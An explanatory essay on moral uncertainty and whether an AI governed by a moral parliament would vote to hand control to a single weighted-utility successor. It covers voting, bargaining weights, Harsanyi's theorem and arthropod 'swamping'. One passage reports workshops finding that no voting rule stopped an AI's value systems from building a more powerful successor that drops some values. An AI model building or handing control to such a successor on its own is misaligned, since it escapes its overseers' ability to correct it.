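# Would an AI run by a moral parliament vote to replace itself with a single maximizer?

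## The moral parliament and the proposal to vote it out

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles, such as whether one may ever kill one person to save five, or whether the suffering of animals counts at all. It differs from uncertainty about facts, because a person can know every fact of a case and still not know which of them matter morally. A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding how to act under moral uncertainty. The agent imagines a parliament in which every moral theory it takes seriously has delegates, with seats in proportion to its credence in the theory (the probability it gives to the theory's being true). The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what they decide.

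Philosophers devised the moral parliament as a thought experiment for people, but a machine could run it literally. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed a version in which each delegate consists of AI models. One model drafts an answer that fits the delegate's moral theory, one rewrites the rival drafts to suit that theory better, and one helps to judge the results. The delegates in such a machine might agree to end the parliament, a possibility that hardly comes up for a person. If they can make binding deals, they may all expect to do better by closing the parliament and handing control to a successor with a single objective.

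### Acting without knowing which morality is right

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) introduces the problem with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She divides 80% of her credence among three versions of utilitarianism, the theory that she should maximize total welfare. She gives 40% to a version that counts only humans, 30% to one that also counts animals such as pigs but treats the welfare of clams as negligible, and 10% to one that counts all animals. She gives the remaining 20% to an absolute rule against eating pork.

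Kira could follow her favourite theory and order the pie, but the result of that policy depends on how she divides up the theories. Someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, but splits that evenly among ten variants, would have to obey egoism if egoism had 10%, because each variant has only 9%. Kira could instead pick the linguine, which is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But then she ignores how much is at stake, which is a slightly duller dinner on one theory and the slaughter of animals on another.

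The main rival to the parliament, which philosophers call maximizing expected choiceworthiness, takes stakes into account. Kira scores each dish according to each theory, multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, adds up the results and orders the dish with the highest total. She probably gets the curry. The method needs a common scale for comparing, say, the wrong of breaking an absolute rule with the loss of some welfare, and there is no agreed way to build one. It is also prone to fanaticism, in which a theory that Kira thinks very unlikely determines her decisions because the stakes would be enormous if it were true.

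Some philosophers deny that there is a problem for a moral parliament to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that externalists such as Weatherson and Harman think what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever they believe about them.

### Bostrom's proposal

According to Newberry and Ord, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the parliament in 2006 and then developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom introduced it to the public in a 2009 blog post. The post, *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009), points out that it is hard to compare values even across closely related theories. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, while average utilitarianism ranks them by happiness per person. The birth of a fairly happy child into a very happy population might add 5 units to the total and lower the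 average by 2. It is hard to see how someone with credence in both theories should weigh the 5 against the 2.

Bostrom suggested letting the delegates bargain. He imagined a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The parliament would mostly choose selfish acts, but the utilitarian delegates, with 10% of the seats, would win concessions on the issues they cared about most by giving way on others. The person might then give part of their income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and otherwise live entirely for themselves.

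Under plain majority voting, ninety delegates who can win every vote would have no reason to bargain with the other ten. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if an action's probability equalled its share of the votes, which gives the majority a reason to bargain even with a small bloc. In reality, the agent always takes the action with the most votes, but the delegates never learn this.

He called the model "a kind of metaphor" and left much of it unspecified. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong forum thread in which volunteers tried to formalize the idea, reproduces a comment in which he listed some of the gaps. He wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but had not fully specified the ban, and he had no rule for setting the agenda.

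### What Newberry and Ord made precise

Newberry and Ord named the voting rule proportional chances voting and set out a procedure for it. Before each vote, the delegates negotiate. They can trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote per motion, believing that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance proportional to its votes. Newberry and Ord keep Bostrom's trick of actually choosing the option with the most votes.

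The imaginary lottery can lead delegates to compromise. Suppose sixty delegates favour option A and forty favour option B. Each group values its own favourite at 1 and the other group's at 0, and both value a compromise, C, at 0.9. Under majority rule, the sixty choose A and the forty get nothing. Under the lottery, if everyone votes for their favourite, the sixty expect 0.6 and the forty expect 0.4. Both groups would rather have C for certain, so they agree to vote for it, and C wins the real count.

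That agreement needs enforcement. If the forty vote for C as promised and the sixty go back to A, the sixty expect 0.96, since they have a 60% chance of 1 and a 40% chance of 0.9. If the forty cheat instead, they expect 0.94. Each group does better by cheating whatever the other does, but if both cheat they are back at 0.6 and 0.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the delegates can escape it with a binding deal, which no party can break later, even if it would gain by doing so. Whether the delegates would vote for a successor depends largely on whether they can make such deals.

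Newberry and Ord expect the lentil curry to win in Kira's case. Sixty of her hundred delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the clams, but none strongly opposes the curry.

Newberry and Ord leave it to common sense how many decisions the parliament should take at once, and they admit that this has a drawback. A parliament might have three theories with equal seats and vote separately on three yes-or-no motions. Each motion brings a gain of 1 according to two theories and a loss of 3 according to the third, and each theory is on the losing side once. Every motion passes by two to one, but each theory ends with a net loss of 1, so all the delegates would have preferred to reject all three motions. Decision theorists call such a sequence dominated. Newberry and Ord note that the problem shrinks as the parliament bundles more decisions together and disappears if it settles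 everything in one omnibus decision, but a person could never work through a decision that size. A machine's delegates might not need to go through every future choice if they can agree on an objective and build an agent that pursues it.

### What the delegates would be signing

We need a few terms from decision theory to state that deal exactly. A delegate's utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the delegate prefers. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a doctor choosing among three drugs for a skin complaint. One is certain to cure the patient partially, which has a utility of 90. Another would cure the patient completely, with a utility of 100, and the third would kill the patient, with a utility of −100, but the doctor can't tell these two apart.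 Prescribing either one therefore has an expected utility of 0, compared with 90 for the first drug, so she should prescribe the first.

The successor combines the delegates' utility functions into one by taking a weighted sum. It multiplies each delegate's utility by that delegate's weight and adds up the results. Suppose plan X is worth 10 to one delegate and 2 to another, while plan Y is worth 7 and 6. With weights of 1 and 1, Y wins by 13 to 12. Doubling the first delegate's weight makes X win by 22 to 20.

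A credence is a probability that determines a delegate's share of the seats, whereas a weight multiplies utilities whose units are arbitrary. At the same weight, a delegate who reports utilities on a scale of 0 to 1,000 has a hundred times the influence of one who uses a scale of 0 to 10. Giving a delegate with 20% of the seats a weight of 0.2 therefore doesn't determine that delegate's influence until someone also sets the scales. Bargaining theory has ways to avoid this problem. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applies the theory to the parliament. The theory's best-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the option with the largest product of the delegates' gains.

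A policy here is a complete plan for what the agent does after each thing it might observe. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no change to it would make it better for one delegate without making it worse for another, where each delegate judges by its own beliefs. Delegates can disagree about facts as well as values, so two of them may welcome the same bet because each expects to win it.

"A single maximizer" can mean two different machines. A fixed successor maximizes a weighted sum of the delegates' utilities. It can learn about the world and change its actions in response, but the weights never change. A shifting-weight successor multiplies each delegate's weight by the probability that the delegate gave to what the successor has since observed. If two delegates start with equal weights, and one gave an observation a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.3, the first now has three times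 the weight of the second. The main argument for this design is a theorem about Pareto-optimal policies for parties with different beliefs. A delegate gains weight by predicting accurately, which doesn't show that its moral theory is true.

Either successor would come out of a deal that all the delegates accept, but some delegates could also impose a successor on the rest. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter reports that two workshops in Boston struggled with this problem. They considered an AI that runs on several value systems and votes on whether to build a more powerful successor that would keep only some of them. The value systems that the successor would keep would vote for it, and the rest would vote against it. None of the voting rules that the participants tried reliably prevented such a successor from being built.

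### Swamping

For an AI that might care about animals, the choice of design matters most when the animals are very small and very many. Swamping happens when such animals dominate an impartial agent's priorities. Their numbers are easy to get wrong. Smithsonian Magazine's *Earth Might Be Home to 20 Million Insect Species* puts the insects alive at any time at about ten quintillion, or 10^19. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, pooled measurements from around 500 sites and got the same figure for all the arthropods in the world's soils, give or take a factor of two. More than 95% of those are mites and springtails, which are not insects. On the central estimate, that leaves at most about 5 × 10^17 other arthropods in the soil, and those above ground add little to the count. The popular figure for insects is therefore probably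 too high by a factor of ten or more. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that there are 5 × 10^16 ants, excluding those that live in trees, with a range from 1 to 9 × 10^16.

Those ants alone number some six million for every living person. If an agent counted an ant's welfare at a millionth of a person's, ants would outweigh humanity about six to one. Adding back the mites and springtails brings the total to over a billion arthropods per person. If the agent counted each at a millionth of a person and gave only 1% credence to the view that they matter at all, they would still outweigh humanity about twelve to one in an expected-choiceworthiness calculation. These counts show how easily arthropods can dominate such a calculation, but not whether a mite feels anything or how much good a given sum of money could do for it.

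Newberry and Ord use a case like this against the expected-choiceworthiness method. Under that method, a theory on which killing the smallest insect is as bad as killing a human being could dominate a person's decisions even if that person thought it almost certainly false. In a parliament, the same theory would get only a few seats. Its delegates could use all their bargaining power on insects, but they could not gain more power by claiming that the stakes are astronomical.

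Although a parliament resists fanaticism, it can rank options in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each time by two thirds of the votes. Newberry and Ord regard some such defect as almost unavoidable for any method that resists fanaticism. A successor that adds up weighted utilities would lose the parliament's protection because it has no seats to cap anyone's influence. Any defence it has against swamping must come from the way the delegates set their scales and weights.

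### Two delegates and one budget

A small example is enough to compare the designs. An AI has a moral parliament with two delegates. The human-centred delegate, with credence 0.8, cares only about the welfare of people. The all-animals delegate, with credence 0.2, cares about the welfare of every creature that can feel, including people. They have one budget to divide between work that helps people and work that helps animals. Whether insects can feel is a question of fact. The delegates may disagree about it, and evidence may arrive after they have made their deal. The credences are shares of the seats, and the voting rule does not directly convert them into shares of the budget.

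There are three answers to whether these two would vote to replace their parliament with a single maximizer. The first is that they would, and that they should agree once on how much each delegate's utility counts, then build a successor that keeps those weights fixed. The second is that they would, but with weights that change, because delegates who disagree about the facts will each want a successor that gives more weight to whichever delegate predicts better. The third is that they would not, and that the AI should keep its parliament and let the seats change as it learns more about ethics.

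## The case for replacing the parliament with one fixed objective

In a 2014 online discussion of the moral parliament, one participant pointed out that a parliament able to make deals might as well choose a single goal and follow it from then on. That would end the agent's moral uncertainty, at least formally. The participant added the condition that the goal has to respond to facts the agent discovers later.

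The argument is that delegates who settle each decision separately miss trades between decisions that would benefit them all, so they would all prefer to agree on one policy covering every decision. If they can also mix policies by lottery, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. An agent that maximizes the same sum could then carry out the policy without the parliament.

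### Swaps between decisions

Suppose an AI runs a city's services and gives equal credence to two moral theories, so its parliament has a liberty delegate and a welfare delegate with the same number of seats. The AI has to decide whether to put cameras in the streets and how to spend the hospital budget. For the liberty delegate, getting its way is worth 10 on the cameras and 1 on the hospital budget. For the welfare delegate, these values are reversed. Losing a decision is worth 0 to either delegate.

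If the two delegates bargain over the cameras alone, neither has anything to offer the other, and the natural result is an even chance for each. The Nash bargaining solution gives the same answer if they get nothing without a deal. When the liberty delegate gets its way with probability p, the two gains are 10p and 1 − p, and their product is largest when p is one half. Bargaining over the hospitals alone also gives each an even chance. Each delegate then expects 5 from the decision it cares more about and 0.5 from the other. If they bargain over both decisions at once, the welfare delegate can give up the cameras in return for the hospitals.

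| Arrangement | Liberty delegate | Welfare delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance on each decision | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Liberty decides the cameras, welfare the hospitals | 10 | 10 |
| Liberty decides both | 11 | 0 |
| Welfare decides both | 0 | 11 |

The swap nearly doubles what each delegate gets. Both would also gain from it if only one of the two decisions were going to come up and the AI did not yet know which. If the two are equally likely, splitting whichever decision comes up is worth 2.75 to each delegate on average, while assigning the cameras to one and the hospitals to the other is worth 5 to each.

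This is awkward for defenders of case-by-case bargaining, because the AI chooses the split even though every moral theory to which it gives any credence ranks the swap higher. The same problem arises in Newberry and Ord's example, where three motions all pass and leave every theory worse off. Bargaining once over a complete policy would avoid the problem in both cases.

### From one policy to a weighted sum

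The weights can be found on a graph where each available policy is a point, with the liberty delegate's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the welfare delegate's on the vertical axis. A lottery between two policies lies on the straight line between their points, so if the delegates can use any lottery they like, the available points form a shape with no dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this shape. Because the edge has no dents, a straight line can touch it at that point with the whole shape on one side. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the weights, and no available policy has a higher weighted sum than the one where the line touches.

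In the city example, equal weights give the swap a score of 20 and every other arrangement in the table a score of 11. With unequal weights, the swap still wins outright unless either the liberty delegate or the welfare delegate has at least ten times the other's weight.

This argument depends on the delegates being able to choose lotteries over policies. Suppose two delegates have only three policies, worth 10 to the first and 0 to the second, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. The third policy, the compromise, is Pareto-optimal because switching to either of the others hurts one delegate, but no weights select it. With equal weights it scores 8 against 10, and giving one delegate more weight widens the gap between that delegate's favourite and the compromise. If the delegates can instead toss a fair coin between the two extremes, each expects 5, so both prefer the coin toss to the compromise.

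The argument also assumes that the delegates maximize expected utility, which delegates for some moral theories would not do. The delegates must also agree on the probabilities, since those with different beliefs may prefer weights that change with the evidence.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The graph shows that one chosen policy maximizes some weighted sum. It doesn't show that the AI should rank everything else by that sum, and a successor needs a ranking in situations nobody planned for. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about rankings, which *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls the seminal work on combining people's preferences under risk.

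Harsanyi assumed that each person, and also the group, ranks lotteries over outcomes in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. There are four of these:

- Any two lotteries are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
- The ranking never runs in a circle.
- If one lottery is better than another and the other is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. This rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no odds could compensate for them.
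- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two is better.

Anyone whose ranking satisfies the axioms acts as if they were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that this function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, much as the same temperature can be expressed in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

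Harsanyi's remaining assumption is a Pareto principle, which connects the group to its members. In a simple version, if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The Pareto principle requires the group to give the same value to any two lotteries that all its members value equally, so the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages everyone's expected utility, including the group's. The only functions of the members' utilities that always average in this way are weighted sums plus a constant. This version of the principle allows negative weights, under which the group would count a member's gain as a loss. A stronger version, which requires the group to rank one lottery at least as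 high as another whenever every member does, rules them out.

The delegates should be most suspicious of the theorem's assumption about the group, which is that the group ranks lotteries as the axioms require. A group could do this, but a parliament that votes in circles does not. Supporters of a single objective can reply that the delegates should want to stop voting in circles. If the parliament would pay a small amount to move from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, it could keep going round until every delegate was poorer. That is a good reason to want some consistent ranking, but a weaker reason to accept all four axioms, because a ranking can avoid circles and still violate the last one.

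The Pareto principle, at least, doesn't have to hold perfectly. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) studied groups that sometimes prefer an option even though every member ranks another at least as high. If the group never prefers the wrong option by more than ε on its own utility scale, its utility function stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum of its members' utilities. On a scale from 0 to 100, a parliament that never prefers the wrong option by more than 2 points would value every option within 1 point of some weighted sum.

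This helps the case for a successor, since no real negotiation will find every mutual gain. But it also reduces the benefit of switching, because a parliament that misses only small gains and is otherwise consistent already behaves much like a maximizer. The result applies only to groups that have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, so it gives no bound for a parliament whose votes form a cycle.

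### Riedener's version for moral theories

Harsanyi's theorem is about people, but the delegates stand for theories, so it has to be adapted to apply to them. The philosopher Stefan Riedener did this for axiologies, which are theories about which outcomes are better than others, in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020). He replaces the group's members with axiologies and the group's ranking with the uncertain agent's overall ranking. If each axiology and the overall ranking satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the overall ranking also satisfies a Pareto condition, then the agent ranks options by their expected value across the axiologies.

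That conclusion is a form of the expected-choiceworthiness method, the parliament's main rival. Delegates who voted for a fixed successor would be adopting that method, with scales they had negotiated among themselves.

Riedener also uses the theorem to explain how theories with different scales can be comparable. Suppose an agent has equal credence in the liberty theory and the welfare theory and, taking its uncertainty into account, regards a gain of 1 on the liberty theory's scale as exactly as good as a gain of 4 on the welfare theory's scale. Its ranking then gives the liberty theory four times the weight. Since the credences are equal, this difference comes entirely from the exchange rate between the scales. If its credences were 0.8 in the liberty theory and 0.2 in the welfare theory, the same ranking would imply an exchange rate of one to one.

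In *Uncertain Values* (2021), Riedener grants that maximizing expected value is far from self-evident and needs an argument. But the argument derives the exchange rate from the agent's overall ranking, which delegates in the middle of a negotiation do not yet have. If they had one, they would already have settled most of what they are bargaining about.

### Acting on new facts with fixed weights

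A successor with fixed weights can still change what it does. Suppose the human-centred delegate and the all-animals delegate have agreed on equal weights, and the AI can pay for a vaccine for either people or hens. The vaccine for people is worth 4 to each delegate, since the all-animals delegate cares about people too. The vaccine for hens is worth 12 to the all-animals delegate if it works and nothing if it fails, and both delegates think it has an even chance of working. It is worth nothing to the human-centred delegate either way.

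Without more information, the successor pays for the people's vaccine, which scores 8, while the hens' vaccine has an expected score of 6. If it can run a trial first, it will pay for the hens' vaccine if the trial succeeds and the people's vaccine if it fails. This plan has an expected score of 10, so the successor would give up as much as 2 points of weighted utility to run the trial. The trial changes only its estimate of what each action will achieve.

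The same case shows why the 2014 argument came with a condition. The delegates could have agreed to choose between the vaccines by coin toss, whatever the evidence showed. The human-centred delegate would then expect 2 and the all-animals delegate 5. If the trial decides instead, the human-centred delegate still expects 2, but the all-animals delegate expects 8. Both delegates can therefore accept replacing a deal that ignores the facts with one that depends on them, and a weighted sum produces such deals without anyone having to write them out.

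The successor will spend resources to learn whether a vaccine works, because the answer could change which action scores highest, but not to learn whether the human-centred theory is true, because no answer would change its weights.

### Agreeing on one policy

The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that the delegates will agree on any. In the city example, both delegates prefer the swap to splitting each decision, but the liberty delegate could hold out for more. It could demand the cameras outright, plus a lottery that gives it a 40% chance of deciding the hospitals. It would then expect 10.4 and the welfare delegate would expect 6. This outcome is Pareto-optimal, and both delegates still do better than the 5.5 they would each expect from splitting. The welfare delegate can make the mirror-image demand, so they can fail to reach an agreement even though each prefers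 some agreement to none.

A weighted objective also can't guarantee the liberty delegate's demand. The demand scores highest only when liberty has a weight of ten and welfare a weight of one, and even then it ties at 110 with the swap and with letting the liberty delegate decide everything. A successor given only these weights could therefore leave the welfare delegate with nothing, though the parliament had promised that delegate 6. To prevent this, the delegates would have to write the lottery into the successor's instructions or hold it before building the successor.

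Economists have met a similar problem. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* lists a debate about distributional equity, which goes back to Peter Diamond in 1967, among those that Harsanyi's theorem started. Diamond objected that a weighted sum can assign the same value to giving one person a prize outright and to tossing a coin for it, even though the coin toss seems fairer.

Some delegates may also think they would do better by waiting. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests that a compromise in a political dispute should give each side a share based on its chance of winning if the fight went on. It compares a small but growing movement, such as the one to reduce wild animal suffering, to start-up founders deciding whether to sell early. A delegate sure of its own theory may likewise expect good arguments to win it more seats.

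Whether conflicting expectations prevent an agreement depends on what the delegates have to trade. Suppose the liberty and welfare delegates each expect to end up with 70% of the seats. Each then expects 7.7 from separate bargaining but would get 10 from the swap, so both agree to it. If they only had a fixed sum of money to divide, and both valued it equally, no division could give each of them 70%, so they would keep arguing and the successor would lose the vote.

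### What the handover adds

Once the delegates have agreed on a policy, they still need a reason to hand it to a new agent, because a standing parliament can carry out the same policy by voting as it promised. Its choices would maximize the weighted sum of utilities even if no delegate ever calculated it. This weakens the original argument for a successor, especially if the parliament can reliably keep its deals.

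The handover matters more when deals are hard to keep. If the camera decision comes first and the welfare delegate gives way, the liberty delegate can later break its promise and insist on an even chance in the hospital budget decision. The liberty delegate then gains 0.5, and the welfare delegate's expected return from the hospitals drops from 10 to 5. A welfare delegate that expected this would refuse the swap and keep its 5.5.

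A long series of similar decisions makes cheating less attractive. Each later swap is worth 4.5 more to the liberty delegate than splitting would be, so losing those swaps to gain 0.5 would be foolish. But this protection disappears at the last decision. It is also missing when only one of the two decisions will ever arise, because the delegate that gives way gets no favour in return. Handing over control avoids these problems, because all the delegates give up their power at the same moment and no parliament remains in which to break the deal.

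The delegates could also move towards a shared objective without closing the parliament. In one proposal for formalizing the parliament, they trade changes to their own utility functions instead of promises about votes. The liberty delegate would alter its utilities until it slightly preferred the welfare delegate's hospital plan, and the welfare delegate would do the same for the liberty delegate's camera plan. Each would shift a preference worth only 1 and gain a decision worth 10. Each would then vote for both plans because it preferred them, so the deal would not need to be enforced at the time of the vote.

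If the two delegates kept trading until both had adopted the same weighted sum, they would in effect be a fixed successor. The proposal doesn't go that far, because the delegates may make further changes before the vote and return to their original utilities after it. This makes cheating possible again, since a delegate could change its preferences back too early. It is also hard to change one preference without changing others. A liberty delegate that came to favour the welfare delegate's hospital plan for some general reason would probably change its mind about schools and housing too.

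### What the handover costs

A parliament can work with delegates that only know which options they prefer, but a fixed successor needs a numerical utility for every outcome it might bring about, on a scale common to all the theories. Mistakes in these utilities are more dangerous than mistakes in the weights, which may do little harm. In the city example, the successor would still carry out the swap if someone set a weight five times too high. But if the designers measured the welfare delegate's utility by hospital spending instead of patients' health, the successor would keep raising spending after it had stopped helping anyone. In a parliament, the welfare delegate could object at the next vote.

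The successor also gives up moral learning. If the AI found a convincing argument that the liberty theory was confused, a parliament could take seats away from the liberty delegate, while a fixed successor would keep giving that theory's utility the same weight. The delegates could try to prevent this by adding a branch to the policy for every way the AI's credences might change. They would then have to decide in advance which arguments should count and by how much, and a successor that followed those branches would no longer have fixed weights.

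## Which weights the successor would get

A delegate with few seats has good reason to reject a fixed successor that uses the delegates' credences as weights, even though those are the obvious weights to choose. Suppose the human-centred delegate has a credence of 0.8 and the all-animals delegate has 0.2. Suppose also that each delegate's utility is the fraction of the budget spent on its own cause, ignoring for now the all-animals delegate's concern for people. A dollar spent on people then always adds four times as much to the successor's weighted total as a dollar spent on animals, so the successor spends everything on people. The all-animals delegate has a fifth of the seats but would get nothing, so it would vote against building this successor.

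The delegates can instead bargain over what the successor should do and then work out which weights would lead it to do that. These weights usually differ from the credences.

### The bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and treat the parliament purely as a bargaining problem. Their model has a list of moral theories, the agent's credence in each, a utility function for each, a set of options that includes lotteries, and a disagreement point. The delegates consider only options that leave every one of them at least as well off as the disagreement point. Among these, they choose the option that maximizes

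(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

Here uᵢ is delegate i's expected utility from the option, dᵢ is its utility at the disagreement point, and pᵢ is the credence in its theory. The delegate's gain is uᵢ − dᵢ.

This rule is the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. The standard version, which John Nash published in 1950, has no exponents. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, explain that the standard version is the only rule that meets four conditions: rescaling anyone's utilities doesn't change the outcome; the outcome is Pareto-optimal; parties in identical positions get identical utilities; and removing an option the parties would not have chosen anyway changes nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the third condition, because a theory with more credence should have more influence.

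The exponents also make it harmless to count the same theory twice. If the agent splits a theory into two identical copies and divides the credence between them, the product stays the same, since x^0.3 × x^0.1 = x^0.4. For a person who follows only the theory they find most credible, the same split can change which theory they follow.

### From the bargain to the weights

The option with the largest product also has the largest logarithm of the product, which is

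p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂) + … + pₙ log(uₙ − dₙ)

If a delegate's utility rises by a small amount, its term in this sum rises by about that amount times pᵢ / (uᵢ − dᵢ). Now use those fractions as weights:

wᵢ = pᵢ / (uᵢ − dᵢ)

Suppose some other option had a higher weighted sum than the agreed one. The delegates could then increase the product by agreeing to a lottery that gives that option a small probability and otherwise keeps the agreed one. But the agreed option already has the largest product available, so no other option can have a higher weighted sum. A successor with these weights would therefore not prefer any other option to the agreed one.

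Each delegate's weight is its credence divided by its gain, so weight times gain equals credence. Each delegate's share of the seats is therefore its share of the gains from the deal, measured in the successor's units. The human-centred delegate receives 80% of those gains and the all-animals delegate 20%.

The weights can be quite far from the credences. Suppose the value of spending on a cause grows with the square root of the amount, so a quarter of the budget achieves half as much as the whole. Each delegate gets a utility of 10 if its cause receives everything, and both get zero without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution then gives 80% of the budget to people and 20% to animals. The human-centred delegate gets a utility of about 8.9 and the all-animals delegate about 4.5. Dividing their credences, 0.8 and 0.2, by these utilities gives weights of about 0.09 and 0.045, so the ratio falls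 from four to one in the credences to two to one in the weights.

A successor with those weights would choose the 80–20 split without further instructions. If the designers had used the credences instead, it would have given people 94% of the budget and animals 6%.

### When a compromise wins

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options. Option A is worth 1 to the first delegate and 0 to the second, option B is worth 0.7 to both, and option C is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. The disagreement point is 0 for both delegates. They report that the Nash bargaining solution is B whenever the first delegate's credence is between 0.3 and 0.7.

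This range follows from the weights. If the delegates agree on B, each gains 0.7, so the weights are p/0.7 and (1 − p)/0.7, where p is the first delegate's credence. B then scores 1, A scores p/0.7 and C scores (1 − p)/0.7. A overtakes B when p is above 0.7, and C overtakes B when p is below 0.3.

If p is 0.8, the delegates agree on a lottery with a two-thirds chance of B and a one-third chance of A, which is worth 0.8 to the first delegate and about 0.47 to the second. The weights are in a ratio of seven to three. If p were 0.9, the change in credences would raise the chance of A but not alter the weights, because the delegates would still choose a lottery between A and B.

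When B wins, any ratio of weights between 3:7 and 7:3 would make the successor choose B, and the formula gives one ratio in this range. Successors with different ratios in the range would all behave the same way while A, B and C are the only options, but they could act very differently if a new option appeared. Delegates who expected new options would want to bargain over those too.

### Why large numbers buy no influence

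Suppose the all-animals delegate multiplies all its utilities by a million. Its gain from any deal becomes a million times larger, so its weight becomes a million times smaller. The two changes cancel out, and the successor does what it would have done before. Kaczmarek and colleagues check this for a tenfold increase in one theory's values. The product rises by the same factor for every option, so the same option still has the highest product.

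A theory therefore can't get a larger share of the budget at the moment of bargaining by attaching enormous numbers to everything. The ratios within a theory still matter. In the city example, the liberty delegate won the cameras because it cared ten times as much about them as about the hospital budget. The cancellation happens only while the delegates are setting the weights, so if a fixed successor later learns that the stakes for one delegate are a million times higher than anyone thought, its weights don't change.

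Delegates can still gain by lying about those ratios. In the three-option example, suppose both delegates have a credence of 0.5, so an honest bargain gives B. If the first delegate claims that B is worth only 0.4 to it, the Nash bargaining solution becomes a lottery with a one-sixth chance of A and a five-sixths chance of B. The lottery is actually worth 0.75 to the first delegate, compared with 0.7 for B, while the second delegate drops from 0.7 to about 0.58. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every way of scaling utilities that leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes is vulnerable to lying unless it lets one party dictate. The designers would need some way to check what the delegates report, such as access to the theories themselves.

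### What happens without a deal

The weights depend on the disagreement point because each delegate's gain is measured from that point. A delegate that would do badly without a deal has a lot to gain from one, so it gets less weight.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. One gives every delegate the worst outcome available to it. Another is a "random dictator" lottery, in which each delegate's chance of deciding everything equals its credence. A third is whatever happens if the agent does nothing. Because they treat bargaining between theories as a metaphor, they think there is no fact about what would happen if it failed, so they look for the disagreement point that gives sensible results.

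In the budget with diminishing returns, the first candidate gives both delegates 0 if they make no deal, and it produces the 80–20 split. Under the random dictator, the human-centred delegate can expect 8 without a deal and the all-animals delegate can expect 2. The human-centred delegate now depends much less on an agreement, so the Nash bargaining solution gives people about 90% of the budget, and the ratio of the weights rises from 2:1 to about 3:1.

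An extreme disagreement point can even make the outcome match the preference of a theory that the agent thinks almost certainly false. Suppose the all-animals delegate has a credence of only 1%, and the choice is between spending everything on people, spending everything on animals, and lotteries between the two. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a general condition under which the unlikely theory's preferred option is chosen outright, which here means spending everything on animals. If a breakdown would leave the all-animals delegate no worse off than its worst option would, the condition holds when the human-centred delegate would lose more than 99 times as much from a breakdown as it has at stake in the choice. They say it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition.

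Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the parliament with a marketplace. Each delegate owns a share of the agent's resources equal to its credence, and without a deal it spends that share as it likes. Credences matter only through these shares, since the paper uses the standard Nash bargaining solution, without exponents. In one case, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. One delegate wants to fund fertility treatment and the other contraception. If each spends half the money, the effects cancel out and both delegates get 0. If they put everything into malaria nets, each gets 3, so they agree to do that. They gain equally and would have equal weights in the successor.

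In the two-delegate budget, however, the marketplace starts at the 80–20 split, which is already Pareto-optimal. Neither delegate can gain from a deal, so the formula would require dividing by zero. The designers could still get the weights from the slope of the frontier, which gives two to one when returns diminish. The formula also fails if one theory ranks all outcomes equally. Its delegate gains nothing from any option, so every product is zero and the rule can't choose between the options. Greaves lists this as an open problem in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, an undated set of slides.

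If an AI actually runs a parliament and the delegates fail to agree on a successor, the parliament continues. Each delegate's gain from the handover is therefore what it expects from the successor minus what it expects from further votes. The better the parliament already works for a delegate, the less that delegate gains from the handover and the more weight it can demand in the successor.

### Weights from other rules

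Expected choiceworthiness uses the credences as weights, once all the utilities are on a common scale. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a form of this as the default method, with departures for theories it cannot handle. With this method, the result depends heavily on the common scale. If the scale made spending on animals worth ten times as much as spending on people, the successor would give animals most of the budget, even though the all-animals delegate's credence is only 0.2.

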